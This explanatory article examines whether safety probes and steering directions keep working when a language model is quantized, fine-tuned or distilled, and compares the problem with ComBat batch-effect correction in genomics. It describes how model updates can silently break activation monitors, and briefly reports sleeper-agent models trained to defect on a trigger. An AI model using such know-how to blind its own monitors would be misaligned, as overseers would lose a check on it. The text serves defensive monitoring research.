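# Do linear probes and steering directions survive a change of model? The evidence, compared with batch-effect correction in biology

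## Probes, steering directions and batch effects

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores an activation for some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering direction is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. Both are tied to one model's coordinates, and developers keep changing their models. Researchers have only recently begun to test systematically whether a probe or steering direction still means the same thing after such a change. Biologists have an older version of this problem, because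 their instruments give different readings from one laboratory or year to the next. They have standard statistical tools for correcting these "batch effects".

### A probe for harmful requests

Take two questions: "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Both come from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words turn up on both sides. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used it to train harmful-request probes on four models, and the recipe is typical. Run each prompt through the model, pick a layer, and record the activation there (Tsatsos averages it over the last eight tokens). Call that vector h. The probe's score is

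w·h + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is an offset. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the request. Only the component of h that lies along w counts. An activation can move a long way at right angles to w and the score will not change at all, which turns out to matter a good deal once the model itself starts to move.

There are two common ways to choose w. The mean-difference direction is the average activation of the unsafe prompts minus the average activation of the safe ones, and requires no training. A logistic probe learns w from the same labelled activations, adjusting the weights until the scores separate the two classes as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe can separate the classes better when the mean difference is not the best direction for telling them apart.

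In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) connect probing and steering directions with one formula, in which the direction w is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ describes how much activations vary within a class, I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable parameter. When λ is very large, w points in almost the same direction as Δμ. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot, and for well-behaved data it approaches the direction a logistic probe would find.

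For example, suppose the class averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, but the variance within each class is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The mean difference, (1, 1), weights the coordinates equally, while the adjusted direction, (0.25, 1), gives the first less weight because it is noisier. If both classes are normally distributed, the chance that a random unsafe example outscores a random safe one is about 0.74 with the mean difference and 0.79 with the adjusted direction.

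That chance is the AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to put the threshold. On types of XSTest prompt held out of training, Tsatsos's probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. The best classifier that used only the prompt's text reached 0.73, so on this test the activations hold information beyond the prompt's vocabulary.

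Steering uses a direction w to change the activation h rather than to read it, replacing h with h + aw, where a sets the strength. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) scales every direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation of one class exactly onto the average of the other. In the running example, the researcher would push the activations of the Python question towards those of the murder question and check whether the model responds differently, perhaps by refusing.

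The direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best steers the model. The toy case suggests a reason, because adding (0.25, 1) moves an activation off the line that joins the two class averages and into a region that may belong to neither class. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects on unrelated text, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), which they attribute partly to the data. The pattern is therefore common but not universal, and evidence that a probe survives a change of model doesn't establish whether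 a steering direction does.

### How models change

The mildest change is quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits (for instance, 4 instead of 16) to save memory and money. The model stays the same apart from rounding error.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. LoRA, a popular form that takes relatively little compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. Engineers can keep the add-on separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the add-on on top of a model that is already quantized. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) covers all of these in one experiment.

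Distillation is fine-tuning on text that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study by training existing open models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Further training is a looser category that covers both successive checkpoints (saved states) of one training run and the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

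All of these changes usually keep the same architecture. Coordinate 700 at layer 14 of the old model has an obvious counterpart in the new one, so an engineer can apply the old probe directly. This doesn't work when the new model comes from another family. Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that two families can differ in the width of their activations and in the number of layers. Even at equal width, they can use different bases, so coordinate 700 in one has no special relation to coordinate 700 in the other. The activations also differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

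Work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger, gave an early hint that transfer depends on the base model. In 2024 Anthropic presented simple linear probes that detected when such a model was about to defect. Tsatsos notes that the probes' directions carried over between sleeper agents built on the same base model but not between different base models.

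### Why reuse matters

Companies already run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini to guard against requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The best probes in the paper, which were small attention networks, beat some language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Plain linear probes did worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic in which a probe on the activations of its model Claude screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The paper reports that this system adds about 1% to compute, an eighth of the overhead of a similar two-stage design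 without probes.

Bakker and Louizos note that when the model changes, a probe's owner may have to collect new labelled activations, reselect the layer, refit the probe and revalidate it. Skipping these steps is dangerous because an old probe attached to a new model of the same width still returns a number for every request, and no error appears when that number stops being informative.

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but the texts change. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks buried in very long ones. That problem is separate from the one examined here, where the model changes and the texts stay the same.

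### Three tests of transfer

Papers use the word "transfer" for at least three different results. In the strictest test, researchers train a probe (w and b) on the old model, freeze it, and measure its AUROC on the new model's activations.

In a weaker test, researchers run ordinary texts through both models, fit a map from one set of activations to the other, and use the map to transfer the probe. They fit the map without labels for the property in question. Sadeghi and Becker fit theirs on neutral sentences. If the transferred probe works, it is because both models encode the property along directions that the map happens to match.

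The third test refits the probe on the new model, using labels. If the refitted probe works, a linear classifier can still detect the property in the new model's activations. This does not show that the original direction carried over, because refitting can find a completely new one. Showing that a direction carried over requires a frozen or mapped probe.

Confusing these tests would hide failures. Duan ran all three on the same models and found that frozen probes often performed worse after fine-tuning, while probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Looking only at the retrained probes would have suggested that little had changed. Bakker and Louizos report the same gap between model families, where transfer sometimes failed even though the property remained easy to decode in the target model.

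A probe refitted on the target model is still useful as a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker subtract 0.5 from each probe's AUROC, then divide the transferred probe's result by the refitted probe's. We call this ratio retention. If the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and the refitted probe has 0.90, retention is 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

### Three senses of keeping its meaning

If the harmful-request probe passes the frozen test with its AUROC intact, it still ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before. In that sense it has kept its meaning, but its old threshold may no longer work. For example, an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but may cause the probe to flag every prompt.

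In a second, stronger sense, a probe survives if it still tracks the same property. This is harder to establish, partly because it is often unclear what the probe tracked in the original model. Tsatsos tested probes trained on XSTest on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, that sound harmful but are benign. On the original models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, so part of what they detect is the appearance of harm. A successor model might distinguish apparent harm from actual harm differently, and a test set in which the two nearly always occur together would not reveal the change. Testing for survival in this sense requires prompts on which different interpretations of what the probe tracks imply different results.

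In the third, causal sense, a direction survives if adding it to the new model's activations changes the model's behaviour in the same way as in the old model, and by a similar amount. This needs separate experiments because the best direction for detection often differs from the best direction for steering, even within a single model.

### A batch effect mistaken for biology

A batch effect is a difference between groups of measurements that comes from the measurement process rather than the thing measured. A well-documented case began when Spielman and colleagues compared gene expression (how active each gene is) in cell lines from people of European or Asian ancestry. They reported that about a quarter of the 4,197 genes tested differed in expression between the groups.

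In *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007), Akey, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data with a less conservative method and got 78%. That seemed implausible, since they had recently estimated 17% for a comparison of European and African ancestry. So they checked the date in the header of each raw data file. The laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006.

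An estimated 94% of genes differed between processing years, while no difference between populations remained after controlling for year. The populations may still differ, because year and ancestry were confounded: they coincided almost completely, so controlling for year would also remove differences due to ancestry. The clearest evidence of a batch effect comes from the European samples alone, where 79% of genes differed between processing years and ancestry could not be the explanation.

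In their reply, Spielman and Cheung agreed that batch and population were completely confounded and acknowledged that the randomization described in their paper had not happened. They still stood by their findings, citing a separate published study that they said confirmed them.

### Model version as batch

The analogy treats each version of a model as a batch, each activation coordinate as a gene, and each text as a sample. The property of interest is harmfulness instead of ancestry. A frozen probe corresponds to a diagnostic score, a weighted sum of gene readings that one laboratory has fitted and another applies to its own measurements. A correction such as ComBat, which removes each batch's shift and change of spread from every gene, might therefore repair old probes without new labels. No published study appears to have used ComBat or quantile normalization (another standard correction,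 based on ranks) to carry a probe between language models, so their effect here can only be inferred from their arithmetic and from experiments with related techniques.

Language models are in one respect easier to compare than biological samples, because the same text can be reused indefinitely. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that identical blood samples analysed in separate batches can give substantially different data, and a laboratory has only a limited amount of each sample to compare. Anyone with access to two models can run the same thousand prompts through both and look at the differences pair by pair. There is also no reason for all the harmful prompts to end up in one batch and all the harmless ones in the other.

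The comparison with batch effects is weaker in two other respects. A gene is the same gene in every laboratory, but a model's coordinates match only those of models that share its ancestry, so a correction that works coordinate by coordinate has no matching coordinates to use when the new model comes from another family. Also, processing a sample in 2005 instead of 2003 does not change the person it came from, whereas fine-tuning does change the model, sometimes precisely in how it handles harmful requests. Part of the difference between the two versions is then a real change that a correction should leave alone.

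## What a change of model does to a probe's score

Run one text through the old model and the new one, and call the activations at the same layer h and h′. If the two models have the same width, one formula covers any change:

h′ = Ah + c + r

The matrix A and the vector c are the same for every text. The remainder r varies from text to text and collects whatever A and c miss. (The split depends on how one fits A and c; least squares over a sample of texts is an obvious choice.) With b still standing for the probe's offset, a frozen probe on the new model gives the score

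w·h′ + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (b + w·c) + w·r

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Apart from the remainder, then, attaching the old probe to the new model has the same effect as attaching a different probe, with weights Aᵀw and offset b + w·c, to the old model. How much damage the update does depends on how different that probe is.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Activations for benign prompts are normally distributed around (0, 0) and those for harmful prompts around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe has w = (1, 0) and no offset, so its score is the first coordinate. The score of a random harmful prompt minus that of a random benign one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a threshold of 1, the probe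 flags 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of benign ones.

If an update adds (5, 0) to every activation, all scores rise by 5. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the old threshold flags more than 99.9% of benign prompts. A shift of (−5, 0) is worse for a safety monitor, because the probe then catches only about 3 harmful prompts in 100,000 and the lack of alerts is easy to mistake for a lack of attacks. A shift of (0, 5) doesn't change the scores, because it is at right angles to w.

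*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a model update after which refitting the probe changed its AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, but the frozen threshold missed its target false-positive rate. The paper classifies this as damage to calibration only.

If the update triples the first coordinate, the scores again keep their order, but the threshold of 1 now flags 37% of benign prompts and 95% of harmful ones. A real probe uses thousands of coordinates, however, and an update may stretch them by different factors, which can change the order. If the harmful mean is instead at (√2, √2) and w = (1, 1), the classes are still 2 apart and the AUROC is still 0.92. Multiplying the second coordinate by 5 makes it dominate the score and lowers the AUROC to 0.88. Refitting the probe would divide the second weight by 5 and restore the AUROC to 0.92.

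Rotation does more harm. If the class difference in the original example turns by 30°, the harmful mean moves to about (1.73, 1), the AUROC falls to 0.89, and the share of harmful prompts above the threshold falls from 84% to 77%. At 90° the classes differ only in a coordinate that the probe ignores, so the AUROC is 0.5. At 180° it is 0.08, which means the probe scores a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about 92% of the time.

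These threshold figures assume that the benign mean is at the origin and stays there. If the class means are instead (0, 10) and (2, 10), the same anticlockwise rotation about the origin also lowers both classes' scores, and the average benign score falls from 0 to −5. The AUROC is still 0.89, but the old threshold catches practically nothing. A modest rotation can therefore look like a large shift to anyone who monitors only the alarm rate.

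Finally, the update may lose information. Suppose the remainder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the first coordinate. The AUROC falls to 0.84, the threshold flags 24% of benign prompts instead of 16%, and refitting doesn't help because the second coordinate holds no information about harm. In the extreme case, the update sets the first coordinate to zero for every text, and the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.5, as it does after a 90° rotation. Distinguishing the two cases requires refitting the probe, which brings the AUROC to 0.92 after the rotation but leaves it at 0.5 after the loss.

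"Loss" here means that a linear classifier can no longer detect the information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) almost surely gives different prompts different final hidden states. The prompt, including any harmful intent, can therefore still be recovered from the hidden state in principle, even when no linear classifier can detect that intent.

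### The cosine rule for rotations

In the example, a 30° rotation reduced the distance between the average scores from 2 to 1.73, a factor of cos 30°. The general argument is short. Let δ′ be the difference between the class means in the new model, θ its angle to w, and σ the standard deviation within each class, the same in every direction. Under the frozen probe,

- the average scores differ by w·δ′ = |w||δ′| cos θ;
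- the scores within a class have standard deviation |w|σ;
- the separation, measured in standard deviations, is therefore (|δ′|/σ) cos θ.

The best refitted probe points along δ′ and achieves a separation of |δ′|/σ. The frozen probe, at an angle θ to δ′, keeps a fraction cos θ of that separation, or 98% at 10°, 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°.

The rule assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and that the old probe points along the old class difference, so that θ is the angle of rotation. Tsatsos, who derives the rule to study distilled models, offers it as a reference point, not a description of real activations. To compare it with measurements, he converts each AUROC into a separation, √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and divides the transferred probe's value by the refitted one's. This share differs from retention because AUROC compresses differences near the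 top of its scale. In the 30° example, the frozen probe keeps 87% of the separation, but its retention is 92%.

Real activation clouds are far from round. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the formulas for any shape, provided the scores within each class are normally distributed. If δ is the class difference and Σ is again the covariance within a class, the separation is d = w·δ/√(wᵀΣw) and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). The best possible direction is Σ⁻¹δ, which is Sadeghi and Becker's formula with λ = 0. A frozen probe's share of the best separation is again a cosine, but one that accounts for Σ.

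### Why an ordinary cosine can mislead

Many papers report the plain cosine between an old and a new direction as a measure of how much the model has changed, but that cosine depends on the units of the coordinates. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Measuring the first coordinate in units ten times larger divides its values by 10, and multiplying each probe's first weight by 10 compensates. Both probes then give every text the same score as before, but the cosine between their new weights, (10, 1) and (10, −1), is 0.98.

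This is a practical problem because language model activations have a few coordinates with very large values. When Tsatsos compared the harm direction in a base model and its distilled successor, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out. The cosine became stable once he divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate.

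The Mahalanobis cosine removes the dependence on units altogether. For two probes u and v it is

uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) √(vᵀMv))

where M is the covariance of the activations on the texts of interest. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. If the two coordinates in the example above are uncorrelated and initially have equal variance, it is 0 before and after the change of units. When M is the within-class covariance and v is the best direction, it equals the share of separation that u keeps, which makes it the general form of the cos θ rule.

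Ying and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis cosine, with M as the total covariance, on three models and 24 datasets. They trained a probe on one dataset, applied it to another, and compared its AUROC there with its similarity to a probe trained on the second dataset. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC under every condition, while a fit to the plain cosine explained between 6% and 72%. A version that corrected only for each coordinate's own variance explained 0.2% on general language benchmarks. How coordinates vary together evidently affects a probe's score a great deal.

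The measure needs labelled data from the new setting to train the reference probe, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. It also works less well when the reference is a mean-difference direction. These experiments changed the dataset and kept the model fixed, but the algebra also applies to a change of model, as long as the old and new probes use the same coordinates.

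### What identical behaviour guarantees

An update can break a model's probes without changing its outputs, and engineers can do this deliberately. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the activations passing between a transformer's blocks can be rotated without changing any output. The method multiplies every matrix that writes into this stream by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse. The normalization step between blocks divides an activation by its length, which a rotation doesn't alter, so each block receives exactly what it received before.

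A random rotation of this kind would reduce a frozen probe to near chance. In 4,096 dimensions, it would typically leave the class difference almost at right angles to w, with a cosine of around 1/64, and an AUROC of 0.92 would fall to about 0.51. *QuaRot* (2024), a quantization method, uses such rotations to make activations easier to store in 4 bits. Anyone who moves a probe to a model compressed this way has to rotate the probe too, which is easy if the engineers disclose the rotation. Ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to cause this problem, because it starts from the old weights and there is no obvious reason for it to rotate the whole coordinate system.

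*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the symmetry fails in models that normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream. Models whose normalization also subtracts the mean of the coordinates need converting before the symmetry applies.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models have identical outputs, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible affine map, meaning an invertible matrix plus a shift. A model computes a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector. If the model's width is d, the logits of d tokens with linearly independent vectors determine the activation, because they give d equations in d unknowns. If a second model of the same width produces the same logits, its activation solves a second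 system with the same right-hand side. Combining the two systems gives one matrix that converts the first model's activations into the second's for every text.

The proof requires that the activations span all d dimensions and that the token vectors do so in both models. If the differences between token vectors also span the space, the models need only have identical probabilities, not identical logits. The shift appears when the output layer has its own offsets. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, credit closely related theorems to earlier work.

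Under these conditions, every linear probe on the first model's final layer has an exact counterpart on the second's that gives every text the same score. The counterpart undoes the affine map and then applies the old probe. The theorem therefore guarantees that refitting can succeed, but not that a frozen probe will still work.

Most probes read middle layers, where Lee and Kondor leave the question open. Two models could compute the same output in different ways, and their layer-14 activations might be related nonlinearly. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) partly answer the question in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. If training determines a network's outputs, it also determines the intermediate activations up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances. If those layers change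 distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the error is proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is zero when there is no distortion but already 0.46 when the distortion is 10%, and they concede that the distortion is hard to measure. For real language models, the result is a reason to try rotations first, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

Real models' outputs also match only approximately. Lee and Kondor show that if two models' logits are close, their final activations are close to linearly related, though the bound is weaker when the token vectors extend only slightly in some direction. Close probabilities are much weaker evidence of a near-linear relationship. The usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives little weight to tokens that both models give very low probability, even if their logits for those tokens differ enormously. Nielsen and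 colleagues construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose final activations are far from linearly related.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small KL divergence does limit the logit differences if no token's probability is too close to zero. But the limit is almost useless at the scale of a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound on the squared logit distance is more than 20 million times the KL divergence. In the paper's experiments on small image classifiers, students distilled by minimizing KL divergence learned to name bird species as well as their teacher, yet linear classifiers on their activations identified attributes such as crest colour barely better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information.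 Language models may or may not lose concepts in the same way, but matching outputs evidently doesn't guarantee that they won't.

### Which corrections undo which changes

One can correct the new model's activations before applying the old probe, instead of refitting the probe. Four families of correction matter here. The more changes a family can undo, the more numbers one has to estimate from data.

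| Correction | Numbers to estimate at width 4,096 | Can undo | Cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4,096 | An added constant | Rescaling, rotation |
| Shift and scale for each coordinate | 8,192 | An added constant, stretched coordinates | Rotation or other mixing of coordinates |
| Rotation (or reflection) and shift | About 8.4 million | An added constant, a rotation | Stretching |
| Any invertible affine map | About 16.8 million | All of c, and any invertible A | The remainder; information lost to linear probes |

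All the larger families include shifts, and affine maps include every other family in the table. Per-coordinate scaling and rotation overlap, but neither contains the other. A rotation can mix coordinates, which per-coordinate scaling can't do, but it can't rescale each coordinate separately.

A shift correction changes every score by the same amount, so it can make an old threshold usable again but cannot improve a linear probe's AUROC. After a mild update, a usable threshold may be most of what a monitor needs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites concurrent work on compressed models that re-centred a frozen probe's inputs on the new model's mean activation. On that study's main layers, this removed most of the fall in the detection rate at the old threshold.

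ComBat belongs in the second row of the table. In the two-dimensional example, it can correct the tripled coordinate and the shift of 5. But after the 30° rotation, the probe still uses only the first coordinate, and no positive rescaling of that coordinate changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays at 0.89.

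## ComBat: correcting the mean and spread of each feature

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic designed ComBat for small studies and published it in 2007. Many earlier methods needed batches of more than 25 samples, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*. Most studies using microarrays (chips that measure thousands of genes at once) were much smaller. Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011) compared six correction programs in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, and ComBat beat the other five on most measures. It later spread to brain imaging, and Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025) put its citations at more than 8,000 in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*.

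### How the correction works

ComBat describes every reading with one equation, given here as in Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*:

Y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Y is the reading for one gene in one sample, and α is that gene's overall level. X holds the sample's covariates, which are known facts such as the patient's age or diagnosis, and β holds their effects on the gene. The batch shifts the reading by γ and multiplies its random variation ε by δ. (This δ is unrelated to the class difference in the previous section.) Each gene has its own α, β and variance σ² for ε, and a separate γ and δ in every batch.

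The correction then goes as follows.

1. Estimate α, β and σ for each gene, using all batches together.
2. Standardize every reading: z = (Y − α − Xβ)/σ. This puts genes with very different levels on one scale.
3. For each gene in each batch, compute the mean and variance of z. These are the raw estimates of the batch's shift and squared stretch, in standardized units.
4. Pull the raw estimates towards their average over all genes in the batch, which gives γ* and δ*.
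5. Remove the batch's effect and convert back: Y* = (σ/δ*)(z − γ*) + α + Xβ.

Step 4 is what made ComBat suitable for small batches. Five samples say little about the shift of one gene, but a batch contains thousands of genes, and whatever went wrong in the laboratory probably affected many of them in a similar way. ComBat therefore treats the shifts of all genes in a batch as draws from one normal distribution, and estimates its mean and variance from the raw shifts. (It does the same for the variances, using an inverse gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.) For a batch of n samples, the compromise is

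γ* = (nτ² × raw shift + δ² × average shift) / (nτ² + δ²)

where τ² is the variance of the shifts across genes (the prior variance) and δ² is the error variance of the gene in question. Take 20 samples, a raw shift of 1.0, an average shift of 0.4, a prior variance of 0.09 and an error variance of 1. Then nτ² is 1.8, and γ* = (1.8 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.4)/2.8 ≈ 0.79. The gene's own data get 64% of the weight. With only five samples they would get 31%, and the estimate would be 0.59.

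If the gene has an overall level of 6 and a σ of 2, with no covariates, a reading of 9 standardizes to 1.5. Subtracting 0.79 leaves 0.71, and converting back gives about 7.4. Without the shrinkage, the corrected reading would have been 7.

The estimates of shift and spread depend on each other, so ComBat alternates between them until both stop changing. Estimating the spread accurately can take a lot of data. Suppose the variances of the genes in a batch average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one gene has a raw variance of 1.5. The formula in Jodoin and colleagues reduces this to 1.33 with 100 samples, but only to 1.49 with 2,000. They warn that a poor batch-wide average can distort the estimates even with more than about 100 people in a batch.

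Including covariates in X preserves differences that the batch did not cause. The cortex thins with age, so a hospital that scans mostly older people will get lower thickness readings even with a perfect scanner. If X includes age, ComBat subtracts the expected effect of age before estimating the batch's shift, then adds it back at the end. Otherwise, ComBat would count the age-related difference between hospitals as part of the batch's shift and remove it.

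This only works if age has the same effect in every batch. Jodoin and colleagues point out that a scanner that multiplies all its readings by a constant breaks this condition, because it scales the effect of age along with the noise, while ComBat rescales only the noise.

### Keeping one batch fixed

Ordinary ComBat moves every batch to a common average, including the batch used to train a diagnostic score. The score may then no longer suit even the data it was trained on.

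*Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* (Stein, Qu and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GEP80 uses a fixed formula and cutoff to identify high-risk patients from their gene readings. It flagged 7.5% of patients in the batch used to develop it, but more than 43% in three other batches, one prepared with a newer laboratory kit and two from outside trials. Ordinary ComBat brought the batches closer together, but GEP80 then flagged at least 21% of patients in all four, including the original. The paper's modified version, M-ComBat, adjusts the other batches to match the original's means and spreads, and leaves the original unchanged. GEP80 then flagged 7.3% to 7.7% of patients in each batch.

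This closely parallels a frozen probe with a frozen threshold. But the agreement between the shares is weaker evidence than it looks, because giving every gene the same mean and spread in every batch tends to make the distributions of scores similar too. M-ComBat might have produced a figure near 7.5% even if one trial had recruited much sicker patients. The survival data are more informative. In one outside trial, three-year survival among the patients GEP80 flagged was 32% lower with M-ComBat than with ordinary ComBat, so the original cutoff again identified a high-risk group.

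Zhang and colleagues added a reference-batch option to the standard ComBat software. In a simulation with six clean samples in one batch and 600 noisy ones in the other, ordinary ComBat inflated the variance of the clean batch to match the noisy one. Before the correction, a clustering algorithm correctly separated all of the clean batch's 100 informative genes from its 100 uninformative ones. Afterwards, the algorithm got 54.5% right, which is close to chance. When the clean batch was used as the reference, the algorithm got all of them right.

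They also combined one real training set, for the activity of a growth-factor receptor called EGFR, with each of two test sets, and selected a 50-gene predictive signature each time. With ordinary ComBat, the two signatures shared only 20 genes, because each test set had altered the corrected training data. With a reference batch, they shared all 50. Using a reference batch also raised the correlation between the resulting scores and the measured amount of EGFR protein, from 0.32 to 0.44 in cell lines and from 0.13 to 0.30 in tumours.

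A company that releases a new model every few months would face the same problem. Under ordinary ComBat, each release would change the corrected activations of every earlier model, so probes trained on those activations would need refitting. The obvious reference batch is the model the probe was trained on.

### What remains when every feature matches

ComBat does extremely well when features are judged one at a time. In the myeloma data, more than 98% of the chip's 54,675 readings differed between batches before correction, and none did afterwards. *Harmonizing multisite neonatal diffusion-weighted brain MRI data for developmental neuroscience* reports a similar result for scans of newborns at two sites. One of its measures, fractional anisotropy, captures how strongly water in the tissue diffuses in a preferred direction. With sex and age allowed for, this measure differed between the sites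 in 44% of white-matter voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) before ComBat and in 0.2% afterwards.

That test is easy to pass because ComBat is designed to make the means agree. A classifier that combines several features is a harder test. In *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021) used 62 measurements of cortical thickness from each of 505 people, scanned at 64 sites for an Alzheimer's study. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a scan came from a Siemens machine. The median AUROC was 0.89 on the raw data and still 0.66 after ComBat. ComBat does not correct the correlations between brain regions, which differed from site to site.

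Their extension, CovBat, does so in part. It runs ComBat first and sets the covariate effects aside. It then pools the remaining data from all sites and finds the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. CovBat matches the mean and spread of people's scores on each component across sites, much as ComBat does for the original features. It then converts the scores back into thicknesses and restores the covariate effects. In the Alzheimer's study, 37 components covered 95% of the variation. The AUROC for recognizing Siemens scanners fell to 0.46, about chance, while the AUROC for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people rose from 0.74 on the raw data to 0.78 with ComBat and 0.79 with CovBat. In the main analysis, both corrections used every participant's diagnosis as a covariate, including those in the validation half, which may have helped, but the paper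 reports broadly similar results when CovBat learned its correction from only part of the data.

Correlations between features matter even to a linear probe, because they affect the spread of its scores. Suppose a probe adds two coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the score has a variance of 2, and a threshold of 2.83 flags 2.3% of texts. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance is 3 and the same threshold flags 5.1%. ComBat would treat the two cases identically, because each coordinate has the same mean and variance in both.

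CovBat works less well when site effects lie along different directions at each site, because it uses one set of principal components for all sites. When Chen and colleagues simulated site effects along shared components, the distance between two sites' covariance matrices was 30.1 in the raw data, 16.8 after ComBat and 4.6 after CovBat. When each site had its own directions, the distances were 13.2 in the raw data, 13.7 after ComBat and 11.7 after CovBat.

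CovBat can fail to correct a rotation at all. Suppose the activations of an old model form an elongated cloud centred on the origin and tilted 15° below the first axis. An update rotates the cloud by 30°, so that it tilts 15° above the axis. Both clouds have the same spread along each axis, so ComBat changes nothing. In the pooled data the opposite tilts cancel, so the principal components are the two axes, and CovBat changes nothing either.

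Neither method is designed to correct anything about a distribution beyond its mean, spread and correlations. Zhang and colleagues tested four gene datasets after ComBat and found that all four still differed between batches in skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (heaviness of the tails).

### Applying ComBat to activations

With the old model as the reference batch, an engineer runs the same few thousand texts through both models. Call a coordinate's mean and standard deviation m and s in the old model, and m′ and s′ in the new one. Leaving out pooling and covariates, the corrected value of a new activation h′ at that coordinate is

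m + s(h′ − m′)/s′

If a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the old model, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3 in the new one, then a new value of 10 becomes 3. The engineer can also build the correction into the probe instead of changing the activations, by multiplying each weight by s/s′, the old standard deviation divided by the new one, and adjusting the offset. The corrected probe takes no more compute to run than the old one, and the procedure needs no labels.

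The means and spreads should come from a fixed set of texts, stored for later use. In *AutoComBat*, Carré, Battistella and colleagues (2022) recommend the same practice for medical images, so that test data cannot influence the correction. The package combatlearn automates this practice.

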